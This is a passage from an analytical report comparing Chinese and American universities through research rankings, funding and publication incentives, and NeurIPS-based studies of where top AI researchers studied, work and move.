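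| University | Papers (rank) | Highly cited papers (rank) | Share highly cited (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang | 40,492 (1st) | 5,228 (2nd) | 12.9% (180th) |
| Harvard | 36,163 (3rd) | 7,003 (1st) | 19.4% (4th) |
| MIT | 9,905 (105th) | 2,216 (30th) | 22.4% (1st) |

Each of the three universities comes first on one measure. Zhejiang's share of highly cited papers is still above the world average, which is 10% by definition. In the newest edition, which covers 2021 to 2024, MIT, Princeton and Stanford lead on papers in the top 1% (Bergshoeff, 2026, *Leiden Ranking*). That order must be by share, because Princeton is too small to come second by number of papers.

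Chinese critics have also objected to ranking universities by the volume of their papers. *浙大登顶，哈佛跌落，自然指数10年榜首首次易主* ("Zhejiang takes the top, Harvard falls"), a 2026 article in the science magazine 知识分子, quotes Fan Xiudi of Tongji University, who wrote in 2019 that counting papers in chosen journals cannot capture a university's research strength. The objection is fair when judging which university is best, but it matters less for the supply of researchers, because a large university with many competent research groups can train more doctoral students than a small brilliant one.

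The bigger problem with using the Leiden Ranking to judge AI research is that it counts only journal articles and reviews. CWTS's *Indicators* (2025) lists conference proceedings among the exclusions, so a NeurIPS paper adds nothing to a university's total, however many people cite it. A university could therefore rise a long way by publishing more in chemistry and medicine, without hiring anyone in machine learning.

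Reports also disagree about how many Chinese universities are in Leiden's top ten by number of papers. Pagell counts nine, Xinhua's Shao (2026) counts eight in *Chinese universities rise rapidly in global research output, says Dutch researcher*, and 知识分子 counts seven. IREG Observatory's *CWTS Leiden moves to open ranking* lists Harvard third and the University of Toronto tenth, so at most eight of the ten could be Chinese.

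The choice of database can also change which university ranks first. Harvard is third in the Traditional Edition, which uses the commercial Web of Science, but first in the Open Edition, which uses the free OpenAlex database. Van Eck, Neijssel and Waltman (2026) announced in November, in *The CWTS Leiden Ranking 2026*, that CWTS has ended the Traditional Edition. Anyone who compares an old Traditional result with a 2027 result could mistake the change of database for an American recovery.

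### Which ranking put Harvard third

The Standard's *Chinese universities surge past Harvard in global research output ranking* shows that Harvard was third in Leiden's ranking by number of papers. The Lowy Institute commentary from early 2026 wrongly reported that Times Higher Education had just downgraded Harvard to third in the world. Harvard was joint fifth in Times Higher Education's *World University Rankings 2026*.

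The mistake matters because the Lowy Institute used Harvard's position as evidence that American technical education had failed, citing poor school mathematics and remedial calculus classes. Papers from 2020 to 2023 are mostly the work of people who left school long before those results, many of them in other countries. The Standard reported that American universities publish more papers than they did two decades ago, so Harvard fell because Chinese output grew much faster.

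### Positions then and now

The other well-known rankings combine several measures into one score. ShanghaiRanking's *Academic Ranking of World Universities (ARWU)*, which began at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2003, uses six indicators. Nobel Prizes and Fields Medals won by staff and alumni make up 30% of the score, highly cited researchers 20% and papers 40%. Only the remaining 10% adjusts for size. Since prizes often come decades after the work, ARWU is slow to reflect recent improvement. Even so, China Daily (2026) reported that mainland China had 16 universities in the top 100 in 2026, up from 13 a year earlier, while the United States had 37. In the top 1,000, China had 234 and the United States 187.

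Times Higher Education combines five scores. Times Higher Education's *Top universities in China 2027* gives all five for each university, and the weights that the publisher has used since its 2024 edition reproduce Tsinghua's total:

0.295 × 96 (teaching) + 0.29 × 99.3 (research environment) + 0.30 × 94.1 (research quality) + 0.04 × 100 (industry) + 0.075 × 60.6 (international outlook) = 93.9

The teaching score combines a reputation survey with figures such as the ratio of staff to students, and does not involve testing students. Surveys of academics account for about a third of the overall result. Reputation is also protecting American and British universities for now, according to Times Higher Education's *World University Rankings 2027* (2026).

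QS, a British higher-education company, gives even more weight to reputation. Under the method it introduced in its 2024 edition, academics' opinions count for 30% of the score and employers' for 15%. The Chinese universities in its top 200 average 98.9 points on citations per member of staff, compared with 68.0 for the American ones, according to BlueSky Thinking's *QS World University Ranking 2027*. In *China's new phase of global competition*, QS consultant Wei (2026) also finds that the international reputation of Chinese universities trails their scientific output.

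The Nature Index counts papers in selected journals and ignores citations. If four of a paper's ten authors work at Zhejiang University, the university receives 0.4 of a point, and its total is called its "Share". In 2026 the index added 17 applied-science journals, 15 social-science journals and one conference, and Zhejiang overtook Harvard for the first time, by 1,276.9 to 1,259.0. 知识分子 notes that the applied sciences are China's strongest area. But the additions alone would not have put Zhejiang ahead, because Harvard would still have led by about 210 the year before on the longer list. Measured on that list in both years, Zhejiang's Share rose by 236 and Harvard's by only 0.6%.

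The table gives each university's earlier position and then its latest one.

| Ranking and editions | Tsinghua | Peking | Zhejiang | Harvard | Latest positions from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden, number of papers (2006–09, 2020–23) | below 25, top 10 | below 25, below 10 | top 25, 1 | 1, 3 | Pagell |
| ARWU (2016, 2026) | 58, 18 | 71, 22 | 101–150, 24 | 1, 1 | China Daily |
| Times Higher Education (2018, 2027) | 30, 11 | 27, 13 | 177, 34 | 6, 5 (2026 edition) | Times Higher Education |
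| QS (2016–17, 2027) | 24, 14 | 39, 13 | 110, 49 (2026 edition) | 3, 5 | QS |
| Nature Index, universities (2016, 2026) | below 10, 3 | top 10, 6 | below 10, 1 | 1, 2 | 知识分子 |

The early Leiden positions come from the Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道, and those of Tsinghua and Peking in Times Higher Education come from the World Economic Forum (2017). ITIF's *Nine of Top 10 Global Research Universities in China* (2025) reports that Peking was the only Chinese university in the Nature Index top ten in 2016, and that four Chinese universities were in it by 2020.

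Tsinghua and Peking rose on every composite ranking, so the rise is unlikely to be the product of one ranking's peculiar method. Its size is less certain because QS changed its method in the 2024 edition (Duke and da Silva Siqueira, 2026, *QS World University Rankings 2027*), as did Times Higher Education. Zhejiang gained the most, probably because Tsinghua and Peking already had money and reputation ten years ago.

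None of these lists is about AI. The closest is CSRankings, a free website that counts papers at leading computer science conferences and can restrict the count to AI. It credits only professors who can supervise doctoral students and divides each paper among its authors. That makes it a much better guide to doctoral training than Leiden, although larger departments still score higher. The order depends on the years and subjects the user selects, so a quoted position means little without them.

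Times Higher Education's computer science ranking is broader, covering AI, software and cybersecurity together (Ngo, 2026, *Which university tops Asia in global computer science rankings?*). *World University Rankings by Subject 2026* reports that Peking rose from 12th to 10th, becoming the first Chinese university in the top ten. China's position there is much weaker than in the Nature Index, where Chinese institutions fill the first 31 places in applied science. Reputation and subject coverage each explain part of the difference, and neither list ranks machine learning separately.

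### Money, doctoral students and recruitment

China began concentrating money on selected universities in the 1990s. Project 211 started in 1995 and supported a little over 100 universities. Project 985 followed in 1998 and eventually covered 39, with Peking and Tsinghua each receiving 1.8 billion yuan over the first three years. The Double First-Class program replaced both in 2017, and membership in it is supposed to depend on results. In 2022 the government publicly warned 15 universities about weak subjects.

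The special programmes provide only part of the money. Chinese universities' spending on research and development nearly tripled before adjusting for inflation, from 99.9 billion yuan in 2015 to 275.3 billion in 2023, according to the National Bureau of Statistics. In Times Higher Education's *Asia University Rankings 2026*, Simon Marginson, who studies higher education at Bristol and Oxford, credits state investment in science for China's rise. The Standard also points to the emphasis on English-language journals and on fields that attract many citations.

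Some evidence suggests that Project 985 itself had an effect. In *Building Global-Class Universities* (2013), Zhang, Patton and Kenney studied 24 universities and found that their international publications grew faster after the project began. Publications grew faster at less famous universities than at Peking and Tsinghua, even after adjusting for funding and staff numbers. But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the project's effect from other changes in Chinese science at the time, and the government had picked universities that were already strong.

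Doctoral students also produce much of the research. China awarded nearly seven times as many STEM doctorates in 2022 as in 2000, and many departments required students to publish before they could graduate. More doctoral students write more papers, which raise the university's rank. A rise in rank is therefore partly a result of the growth in researchers, so it would be circular to treat it as an independent cause of that growth.

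Recruitment from abroad added people who could lead research groups. Shi, Liu and Wang (*Science*, 2023) studied the Young Thousand Talents programme, which offered early-career scientists money to move to China. The recruits later published more papers as heads of their own groups than similar scientists who stayed abroad, mainly because they had more funding and larger teams. This is good evidence that money and staff raise output, and larger teams also mean more students in training.

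### Cash for papers, retractions and home citations

For years Chinese universities paid academics directly for papers. *Publish or Impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) looked at the payment rules of 100 universities and found that a paper in *Nature* or *Science* earned its first author an average of about $44,000 in 2016. Such payments could easily push academics towards whatever the rankings count. In February 2020 the education and science ministries told universities to stop paying per paper and to judge academics on a few representative works.

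China's research output kept growing after the ban on cash prizes for papers. Its total in the Nature Index rose by 22.4% between 2024 and 2025, so the prizes cannot be the main reason for the rise. Promotion, a stronger incentive, still depends heavily on publications, so academics have almost as much reason to write papers as before.

Some of the papers are fraudulent. Paper mills, businesses that sell fake or worthless articles to people who need publications, have affected journals worldwide, but China has a large share of the known cases. *Nature* reported in February 2024 that journals had issued nearly 14,000 retraction notices the previous year and that about three-quarters involved a co-author in China. In 2025, John Ioannidis of Stanford and colleagues tried to correct for this by ranking institutions with penalties for retractions and excessive self-citation. 知识分子 reports that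 75 of the 100 institutions with the heaviest retraction penalties were Chinese. The median Chinese institution fell to about the 14th percentile, while the medians for the United States and Britain were above the 80th.

CWTS excludes retracted papers and self-citations. Well under 1% of China's papers are retracted, too few to account for Zhejiang's total. But a fake paper counts until a journal retracts it, and so do its citations of other papers. Van Eck and colleagues warn that paper mills may seriously distort citation statistics. Ioannidis's result mainly concerns the typical Chinese institution, where few AI researchers train.

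Retraction scandals have affected AI research too, and *Computational Intelligence and Neuroscience* was one of the journals with the most retractions. But getting a fake paper through peer review at NeurIPS is harder than buying a place in a weak journal, so the scandals give more reason to doubt the Leiden Ranking's publication totals than China's number of conference authors.

Citation counts can also be inflated without misconduct, because researchers everywhere tend to cite their compatriots and China has a great many researchers. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay measured this home bias in *Paper Tiger?* (2024) by comparing each country's domestic citations with the number its size would predict. China had the strongest bias of any major country. After they corrected for it, China ranked fourth in citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

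Chinese researchers may cite each other because they work on the same problems and read each other's papers sooner, while Western researchers may overlook good Chinese work. If so, the correction for same-country citations is too harsh. There would still be reason to distrust Leiden's highly cited papers as a measure of influence outside China, because CWTS removes researchers' citations of their own work but not citations from the same country. The Nature Index avoids this problem by not using citations.

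### From a higher rank to more AI researchers

A better university could add AI researchers most directly by hiring more people who can supervise them, and there is fairly good evidence for this. Ruibin Bai, who described the hiring boom in AI, also told Packer and Huang that layoffs at private companies had begun to send people back to universities. At Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, the doctoral intake more than tripled between 2016 and 2021.

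Hiring supervisors adds doctoral students only if the state also allocates places for them. Supervisor numbers and places have often grown together, but Futao Huang's complaint that AI enrolment has grown faster than staff suggests that supervisors are now scarcer than places at some universities. A new professor there might improve the training of existing students without adding any. The supervisors must also work in a field relevant to AI, which general rankings cannot confirm. Carnegie's list of where NeurIPS authors work is a more direct test.

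The claim that higher rankings keep students in China rests more on assumption. Times Higher Education ranked Tsinghua 30th in 2017 and now ranks it 11th, ahead of most American universities that might offer a student a place. Some students plausibly stay for this reason. But US visa restrictions, the China Initiative (a US campaign against spying that fell heavily on Chinese-born scientists) and better jobs in China arrived in the same decade. Semafor attributes the return of some leading researchers partly to anti-Chinese feeling in the United States, a reason unrelated to rankings.

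The Yao Class is one reason to doubt that higher rankings keep graduates in mainland China. Most of its 2016 graduates left to study elsewhere, although QS already ranked Tsinghua 24th in the world. Students that strong probably choose based more on the supervisor or laboratory than on the university's overall rank. A fairer test would compare related subjects, since visa rules and politics affected them at the same time. If rank matters, the share of graduates who stay should have risen most in the subjects where Chinese departments climbed furthest.

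The evidence is weakest for the claim that higher ranks bring in foreign researchers. The 17 mainland universities in the Times Higher Education top 200 average 84 points for research quality but only 51 for international outlook, which reflects foreign students, foreign staff and joint papers with other countries. For outlook, Tsinghua scores 60.6, Zhejiang 53.6 and Huazhong University of Science and Technology 31.5. These scores measure the present mix of people, so they could fail to reflect a recent surge in applications. But foreigners made up only about 7% of China's doctoral students in 2018. If their number doubled and Chinese enrolment stayed the same, the total would rise by only about 7%.

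## Counting AI researchers and where they studied

The talent studies trace individual authors' careers backwards to find how many of a university's people work on AI and where they trained, which its place in a general ranking does not show. MacroPolo (2020) used this approach in the first edition of its tracker, and The Economist and the Carnegie Endowment later adopted it with changes that affect the results.

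### From a paper to a country

The steps are simple, and MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes them in detail:

1. Take the list of papers that NeurIPS accepted in a given year.
2. Draw a random sample of papers and write down every author.
3. Look up each author's first degree, graduate school and current employer on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public pages.
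4. Assign each stage of the career to a country and count.

He Kaiming's career shows how the rules work. He helped write ResNet, a paper on image recognition. 凤凰网 reports that, by *Nature*'s count, it is the most cited study of this century. He earned his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate in Hong Kong, worked at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, and now holds posts at MIT and Google DeepMind.

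MacroPolo would treat him as Chinese-origin because of his Tsinghua degree. His doctorate would count as Chinese too, since MacroPolo includes Hong Kong in China. For his years in Beijing, MacroPolo would have recorded China as his country of work and, separately, the United States as his employer's home country. Today he would count once, as working in America, and MacroPolo would credit either MIT or Google, depending on the email address on his latest paper.

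"Origin" means where a researcher earned a first degree, so a Chinese citizen who went to college in California counts as American. "Work" includes study, so a doctoral student at Peking University counts as working in China.

### Degrees and workplaces since 2019

Figures for the first two editions appear in several publications. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the 2019 results and the original workplace shares for 2022. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) gives the Chinese share of first degrees in 2022, and The New York Times' *In One Key A.I. Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.: Talent* gives the American share.

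| Study and conference year | Authors traced | First degree in China | First degree in US | Work in China | Work in US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacroPolo, 2019 | 675, from 175 papers | 29% | 20% | 11% | 59% |
| MacroPolo, 2022 | 867, from 186 papers | 47% | 18% | 28% | 42% |
| The Economist, 2025 | almost 4,000, from 600 papers | 51% | 12% | 37% | 32% |
| Carnegie Endowment, 2025 | 10,280 of 25,677 | 57% | 13% | 41% | 34% |

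In 2019, China already led in where researchers earned their first degrees but was far behind in where they worked. By 2025 it led in both, though by only five to seven percentage points in where they worked. The two columns are easy to confuse. One chart that spread on the Chinese internet in 2026 showed MacroPolo's 47%, and 虎嗅网 pointed out that the people counted had studied in China but did not necessarily work there.

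The share of authors with Chinese first degrees rose by 18 percentage points between 2019 and 2022. A change in what students chose to study cannot explain such a fast rise, because China's STEM share was about 40% in both 2013 and 2020. Part of the rise could come from more graduates or doctoral places, or from researchers becoming more likely to submit to NeurIPS.

The Economist also counted lead authors and found 2,152 (37%) based in China and 1,810 (31%) in the United States. South Korea came next with 244. China's and America's shares are almost the same as in the sample of all authors. The country totals add up to 5,763, close to the 5,823 papers that the Carnegie Endowment counted, so this tally must cover nearly every accepted paper. It also counts each paper once, so large teams cannot inflate a country's total.

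Nine of the ten universities where the most authors had studied as undergraduates were Chinese. Tsinghua graduates made up 4% of all authors, or about 8% of the Chinese-educated ones. Graduates of MIT, the leading American university, made up 1% of all authors. Tsinghua takes roughly 3,500 undergraduates a year, equal to about 0.2% of China's STEM bachelor's graduates, so its graduates were roughly 40 times as likely as the average Chinese STEM graduate to be in the sample.

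A similar calculation for MIT gives a similar answer, though rounding makes it very rough, so heavy concentration at the top is not unique to China. If none of the nine leading Chinese universities had a larger share than Tsinghua's 4%, together they taught at most 36% of all authors. That would leave at least 15 of China's 51 percentage points, or about three in ten Chinese-educated authors, for other Chinese universities.

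The Carnegie Endowment also reports a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. The percentages show that China's loss is the number of authors in the sample who took a first degree there minus the number who work there now. Both countries' figures therefore include moves made before 2025, some of them 20 years ago.

### Sampling error and missing authors

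MacroPolo gives a margin of error of seven percentage points at 95% confidence. The usual formula is:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ *n*)

With *n* set to 186 papers, this gives a margin of 7.2 points, and with 867 authors it gives 3.3. The smaller figure would be right only if authors were independent of each other, but coauthors often work in the same building and may have studied at the same university. The true margin lies between the two, and MacroPolo used the larger, more cautious figure.

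For The Economist's 600 papers, the cautious margin of error is about four percentage points on each share. The margin on the gap between China and America is between 2.6 and 6.6 points, so a five-point lead in that sample could be due to chance. The lead-author count removes this doubt because it involves almost no sampling.

The Carnegie Endowment's sample is large enough that chance errors are under one point, but the authors in it were not randomly selected. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the data came from OpenReview, the website where researchers submit papers to NeurIPS and enter their own career histories. The study used AI coding tools to process the records, and people checked the results. It traced only authors whose histories ran from first degree to current employer, which left out about 15,400 people.

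The untraced authors could reverse China's lead in workplaces without differing much from the traced ones. That lead is about 660 of the 10,280 traced authors, and the two countries would be level if the United States led by a little over four percentage points among the untraced authors. China's lead in first degrees is much safer. To cancel it, the United States would have to lead by about 29 points among the untraced authors, which is unlikely when it trails by 44 points among the traced ones.

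Older researchers are probably the most likely to be missing. OpenReview collects career histories mainly so that the conference can stop colleagues from reviewing each other's papers, and a professor has little reason to add a degree from 1995. Chinese researchers are younger on average, so a sample of complete histories may contain too many of them. This would help explain why the Carnegie Endowment found that 57% had Chinese degrees, while The Economist found 51%. If The Economist's figure is right for all 25,677 authors, about 47% of the untraced ones have a Chinese degree.

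The two studies also seem to weight people differently. The Economist's sample had about 6.6 authors per paper, while the Carnegie Endowment's 25,677 authors on 5,823 papers average only 4.4. The difference makes sense if Carnegie counted each person once, however many papers they had. In a random sample of papers, a professor with eight papers is far more likely to appear than a student with one, so The Economist gave more weight to prolific authors.

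MacroPolo's records also had gaps. In the 2019 data, Sheehan and Zhuang found exactly 100 Chinese-origin authors at American institutions. They were 56% of all Chinese-origin authors, who made up 29% of the total. These figures imply a total of about 620 authors, but the sample had 675, so MacroPolo probably could not establish a first degree for around 8% of the sample.

### Two versions of 2022

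MacroPolo originally reported that 42% of the researchers at the 2022 conference worked in the United States and 28% in China. The Carnegie Endowment restated these shares as 46.4% and 27.1%, according to the more exact figures in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

Leaving out authors with missing information would normally raise both shares, but China's fell. The omission could explain this only if almost none of the authors left out had worked in America. A different rule for assigning countries fits the pattern better. If people were counted by where their employer has its headquarters, Google's staff in London and Zurich, and Microsoft's in Beijing, would count towards America's share. MacroPolo's *Regional Dives*, a set of regional breakdowns, found that most of Europe's top researchers outside universities worked for American companies. This explanation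 is a guess, but it matches the direction of change for all three groups: America up, China slightly down and everyone else down.

Change since 2022 is best measured with the Carnegie Endowment's figures for both years. In that series, an American lead of 19 points became a Chinese lead of six, a swing of nearly 26 points. Using MacroPolo's original figures for 2022 would make the swing about 20 points.

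Results for smaller groups are even less reliable. In MacroPolo's 2022 data, 38% of top researchers at American organisations had a degree from China, KrASIA reports, and The Economist found roughly 35% in 2025. These figures suggest a small fall, but the Carnegie Endowment reports a rise of four points over the same period. The 2022 sample included only about 360 authors based in the United States, too few to confirm a change of three or four points.

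### A "version 3.0" that nobody should use

*The Global AI Talent Tracker*, a web page on a site that carries MacroPolo's name, has a "Version 3.0" that reports that 38% of leading researchers in 2024 had a first degree from China. It also reports that 59% of researchers work for American institutions and that only 11% of Chinese-educated researchers stay in China. These figures contradict every other study, but they may well be copied because MacroPolo is well known.

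MacroPolo almost certainly did not produce them. The think-tank closed in 2025, and a notice on the same site's archived copy of MacroPolo's regional breakdowns states that "no new work will be published henceforth". The new page lists no authors, and someone has replaced the detailed account of the method with *Methodology*, a few general sentences that give no sample sizes or margins of error.

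The page's figures cannot all be right. Its author claims to have identified every author at three conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and gives a total of 4,622 researchers. He or she also reports that the conferences accepted 9,087 papers between them. That is about one author for every two papers, although NeurIPS papers have several authors each.

Most of the page's headline figures appear to be old figures relabelled. In 2019, 59% of authors worked at American institutions and 11% worked in China. The page's writer seems to have mislabelled the 11% as the share of Chinese-educated researchers who stay, which was 37% that year. The 38% matches MacroPolo's 2022 figure for the share of researchers working in America who were educated in China. The claimed rise "from 29% to 38%" leaves out MacroPolo's figure of 47% for 2022. The genuine third edition is the Carnegie Endowment's study.

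### Digital Science's count of active researchers

Digital Science's wider count includes everyone in its database who publishes AI research, at NeurIPS or elsewhere. According to Ellis, its study covered 2000 to 2024, when yearly output grew from just under 10,000 AI publications to 60,000. Ellis's summary does not define an "active" researcher, and a threshold of one paper in five years would give a very different total from three papers in one year.

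The published totals have also changed a good deal. Future Campus' *China Has AI Lift Off* reports that in 2025 Digital Science counted 30,000 active researchers in China, 20,000 in the European Union and 10,000 in the United States. On those round numbers, China was level with the EU and America combined, and adding Britain would have put it behind. The Economist put China ahead of all three combined, so it must have had newer figures. By November 2026, 凤凰网 was quoting 51,000 for China and 14,000 for the United States.

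An increase of 70% in little over a year is too large to come from new researchers alone. Digital Science may have changed its definition or improved its coverage, and until it explains which, the two totals are not reliable evidence of a trend.

Digital Science's count probably misses many American researchers, so its ratio of 3.6 to 1 is likely to overstate China's lead. If 34% of the 25,677 NeurIPS authors work in the United States, that is about 8,800 people, or 88% of Digital Science's first American total and 63% of its second. It is hard to believe that well over half of America's active AI researchers had a paper at one conference in one year. The equivalent figures for China, 35% and 20%, are easier to accept.

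Another count gives more reason to doubt the American figure. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, July 2025) summarises a report that put China's AI research workforce at 52,000 in 2024, up from under 10,000 in 2015. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had the most researchers, with 3,453, and Tencent had 992. The Chinese total is almost the same as Digital Science's newer one, but the headline implies that China still has fewer researchers than the United States, while Digital Science counted far more in China.

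The student shares, 47% in China and about 30% in the West, are more informative than the totals. But a publications database does not normally record enrollment, so the company probably infers career stage from when a person first published, which would misclassify some people.

Without students, Digital Science's newer totals become about 27,000 for China and 9,800 for the United States, still a ratio of 2.8 to 1. If the same student shares applied to NeurIPS authors, non-students in China would make up about 22% of all authors and non-students in the United States about 24%. This rough calculation suggests that China's narrow lead at the conference may consist entirely of students. MacroPolo recorded whether each author was a graduate student, so a new edition could check this directly. Students do much of the work behind most papers, however, so leaving them out would be wrong for most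 purposes.

### Promotion rules and silent laboratories

Nobody has measured how much Chinese promotion rules and American secrecy distort the counts, but we can work out how large the effects would have to be to matter.

According to the Carnegie Endowment's figures, China has 1.19 NeurIPS authors for every one based in the United States. If Chinese researchers were 19% more likely than equally able Americans to submit work to NeurIPS and have it accepted, the two countries would have the same number of able researchers. A difference of that size is quite plausible when a researcher's career depends on the paper.

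The incentive explains the rise since 2019 much less well. Chinese universities already rewarded papers heavily in 2019, when only 11% of authors worked in China, and in 2020 the government told them to rely less on papers. Promotion rules could account for the rise only if their effect had grown several times over while the government was discouraging the practice.

Secrecy in American companies has grown during the period, so it is a better candidate explanation. Stan reports that Google was the top institution for these researchers in 2022, and that Peking and Tsinghua had taken the first two places by 2025. Part of that change may reflect people at Google publishing less while still working there. Researchers who move from universities to leading technology companies also tend to fall behind in AI publications compared with those who become professors.

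If the Carnegie Endowment's shares apply to all 25,677 authors, China's lead is about 1,650 people. To close that gap, American laboratories would need to employ that many more unpublished researchers of the same standard than their Chinese rivals do. The Economist counted 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, although some worked in marketing or design. A few teams of that size could close most of the gap, so nobody can be sure from conference papers that China employs more top researchers than America does.

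More than four authors earned their first degree in China for every one who earned it in the United States. Many of the uncounted researchers at American companies also have Chinese degrees, so adding them would narrow the gap only a little.

Reviewers' preferences are unlikely to explain much of either lead. MacroPolo notes that NeurIPS reviewers mostly do not see authors' names, although senior area chairs and programme chairs do. The conference can accept a paper even if its authors do not attend, so a venue in the United States need not exclude researchers who cannot get a visa.

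### A larger conference, and only one

NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and about four times as many in 2025, so a country's share could fall even as its output grew. American institutions had 59% of authors in 2019, which corresponds to roughly 840 papers, and 1,810 lead authors in 2025. American output at the conference more than doubled while its share fell by over a third. Chinese output rose about fourteenfold, from the equivalent of some 160 papers.

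The acceptance rate has stayed between 21% and 26%, and MacroPolo describes the authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. That label is loose, since the conference selects from submitted papers and does not rank researchers. If many of the new submissions are weaker, accepting the same proportion lowers the standard. China could then have gained authors partly because the conference now accepts papers it would once have rejected.

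The best way to test whether the conference's growth explains China's lead is to look only at the papers chosen for oral presentation, about the top 2% of submissions. MacroPolo (2019) found that Chinese-born researchers produced about 25% of the upper-tier work at the 2018 conference but only about 9% of the most elite. Four years later, it traced all 955 people who wrote the 190 oral papers, so there was no sampling error. Far more of them still worked in the United States than in any other country. If China also leads among 2025 oral-paper authors, the conference's growth cannot be the explanation.

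The choice of conference also matters, because NeurIPS leans towards the theory of neural networks and deep learning, while researchers in computer vision, language or robotics often prefer their own conferences. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), in *From Beijing to San Francisco*, analysed every paper NeurIPS accepted in 2025 and found that research was gathering in Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco. This confirms the pattern within NeurIPS but cannot show whether it holds elsewhere. According to MacroPolo, studies based on citations tend to give China a substantially larger share of AI research, especially when they include very large numbers of papers.

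Data on jobs could be used to count AI researchers without relying on publications, but they cover China poorly. A study by the think tank interface followed more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals and found the most in the United States and India. It left out China's domestic workforce because the data were too limited, so it cannot show whether India has more AI workers than China.

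## Who stays in China, who leaves and who returns

The talent studies also compare where authors earned their first degrees with where they work now, which shows who has moved. Reports that Chinese researchers are staying in China, returning or remaining in America can all be true, because they describe different groups.

Yang Zhilin belongs to several of these groups. He earned a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua in 2015 and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, then returned to China, where in 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. In 2019 he counted against China's retention rate because he was in America. If he published at NeurIPS today, he would raise both the retention rate and the return rate.

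### Staying, returning and leaving a job

| Measure | Who is in the group | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention rate: share now working in China | Authors with a Chinese first degree | about a third | 57% or 58% | 68% or 69% |
| Return rate: share now working in China | Those who also have a foreign graduate degree | 12% | – | 28% |
| Follow-up: share who had moved to China | 100 Chinese-educated authors working in America in 2019 | – | – | 10% |

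Separate studies give similar retention rates. For 2019, The Economist's figure is about a third and Sheehan and Zhuang's is 37%, a difference of six or seven people in a group of about 180. The Carnegie Endowment gives 57% for 2022 and 69% for 2025, when The Economist found 68%. China's rate was unusually low in 2019. It is now higher than Europe's 60% but still lower than South Korea's 77% and America's 89%.

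Retention does not mean that someone never left. It includes returnees, so the rate can rise because fewer people go abroad or because more of them come back:

retention rate = share who never took a graduate degree abroad + (share who did × return rate)

2019: 28% + (72% × 12%) ≈ 37%

2025: 57% + (43% × 28%) ≈ 69%

This calculation assumes that all Chinese-educated authors who now work abroad have a foreign graduate degree. Some are still studying, and others left after earning a doctorate in China, so the calculation probably overstates the number of returnees. Even so, most of the change comes from people who never left for graduate school. If the return rate had stayed at 12%, retention would have reached 62%. If as many people had gone abroad as in 2019, the higher return rate would have raised retention only to 48%. The 2019 return rate is also uncertain because it is based on about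 15 returnees.

A higher retention rate does not necessarily mean that fewer people went to America. Chinese-educated authors working there made up about 16% of all NeurIPS authors in 2019 and between 12% and 14% in 2025, but the conference accepted about four times as many papers in 2025, so their number roughly tripled. The number working in China rose about fifteenfold. Some of those extra authors may be people who would have stayed anyway but would not have submitted to NeurIPS a few years earlier. Many are doctoral students, who could still leave after they graduate.

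For their follow-up study, Sheehan and Zhuang took the 100 Chinese-educated authors who were at American institutions in 2019 and looked up where they were in 2025. They found 87 still at American institutions, ten in China and three elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdocs. The ten who went to China included Yang and another founder, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors at top universities.

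Ten of the 100 people in the sample moved to China in six years, a loss of less than 2% a year. With a sample this small, the true share who moved could be from about 5% to 18%, but a mass return would have shown up. The study does not cover people who arrived after 2019 or who never applied. Sheehan and Zhuang think America is keeping the researchers it has while attracting a smaller share of new ones.

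### Where each country's researchers come from

The Carnegie Endowment's figures for 2025 show how differently the two countries fill their laboratories. Multiplying the share of authors with a first degree from a country by that country's retention rate gives the share who studied and now work there:

China: 57% × 69% ≈ 39% of all authors, out of 41% who work in China

United States: 13% × 89% ≈ 12% of all authors, out of 34% who work in the United States

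About 95% of authors working in China took their first degree there, while about two-thirds of those working in America took theirs outside the country. The share of authors at American institutions with an American first degree has hardly changed. It was 31% in 2019 and, by this calculation, 34% in 2025.

The return rate makes it possible to split China's 41 points further. About 32 points come from people with a Chinese first degree and no foreign graduate degree, at most seven from returnees, and about two from people who took their first degree abroad. Returnees may matter disproportionately, since they founded or lead some of the best-known companies, but they make up at most about a sixth of the authors who work in China.

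### Net flows and the ratio of 30 to 1

The Carnegie Endowment's net figures, a gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a loss of 1,729 for China, don't show how many people moved in each direction. About 5,860 of the authors it traced had a Chinese first degree, and 31% of them, or some 1,800, worked elsewhere. Given the net loss of 1,729, only about 90 people had moved to China from other countries. The workplace shares suggest up to 170, but rounding could explain the difference. The United States lost about 150 of its own graduates and gained about 2,300 people.

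China's retention rate is rising, but it still has a net loss of researchers. A country that trains more researchers can lose more of them even when a larger proportion stay. As a share of the researchers it trained, China's net loss fell from about 41% in 2022 to 30% in 2025.

The ratio of 30 to 1 means that for every author with an American first degree who works in China, 30 with a Chinese first degree work in America. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes that one author too broadly, as a researcher who "made the reverse move from the United States to China", which would include returnees such as Yang. The ratio leaves them out because their first degrees are Chinese, but it includes Chinese citizens who went to college in America and then went home.

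Much of the imbalance comes from the sizes of the two groups. Authors with a Chinese first degree outnumber those with an American one by 4.4 to 1, so even if both groups were equally likely to move, there would be 4.4 Chinese-educated authors in America for every American-educated author in China. After adjusting for group size, a Chinese-educated author is about seven times as likely to work in America as an American-educated author is to work in China.

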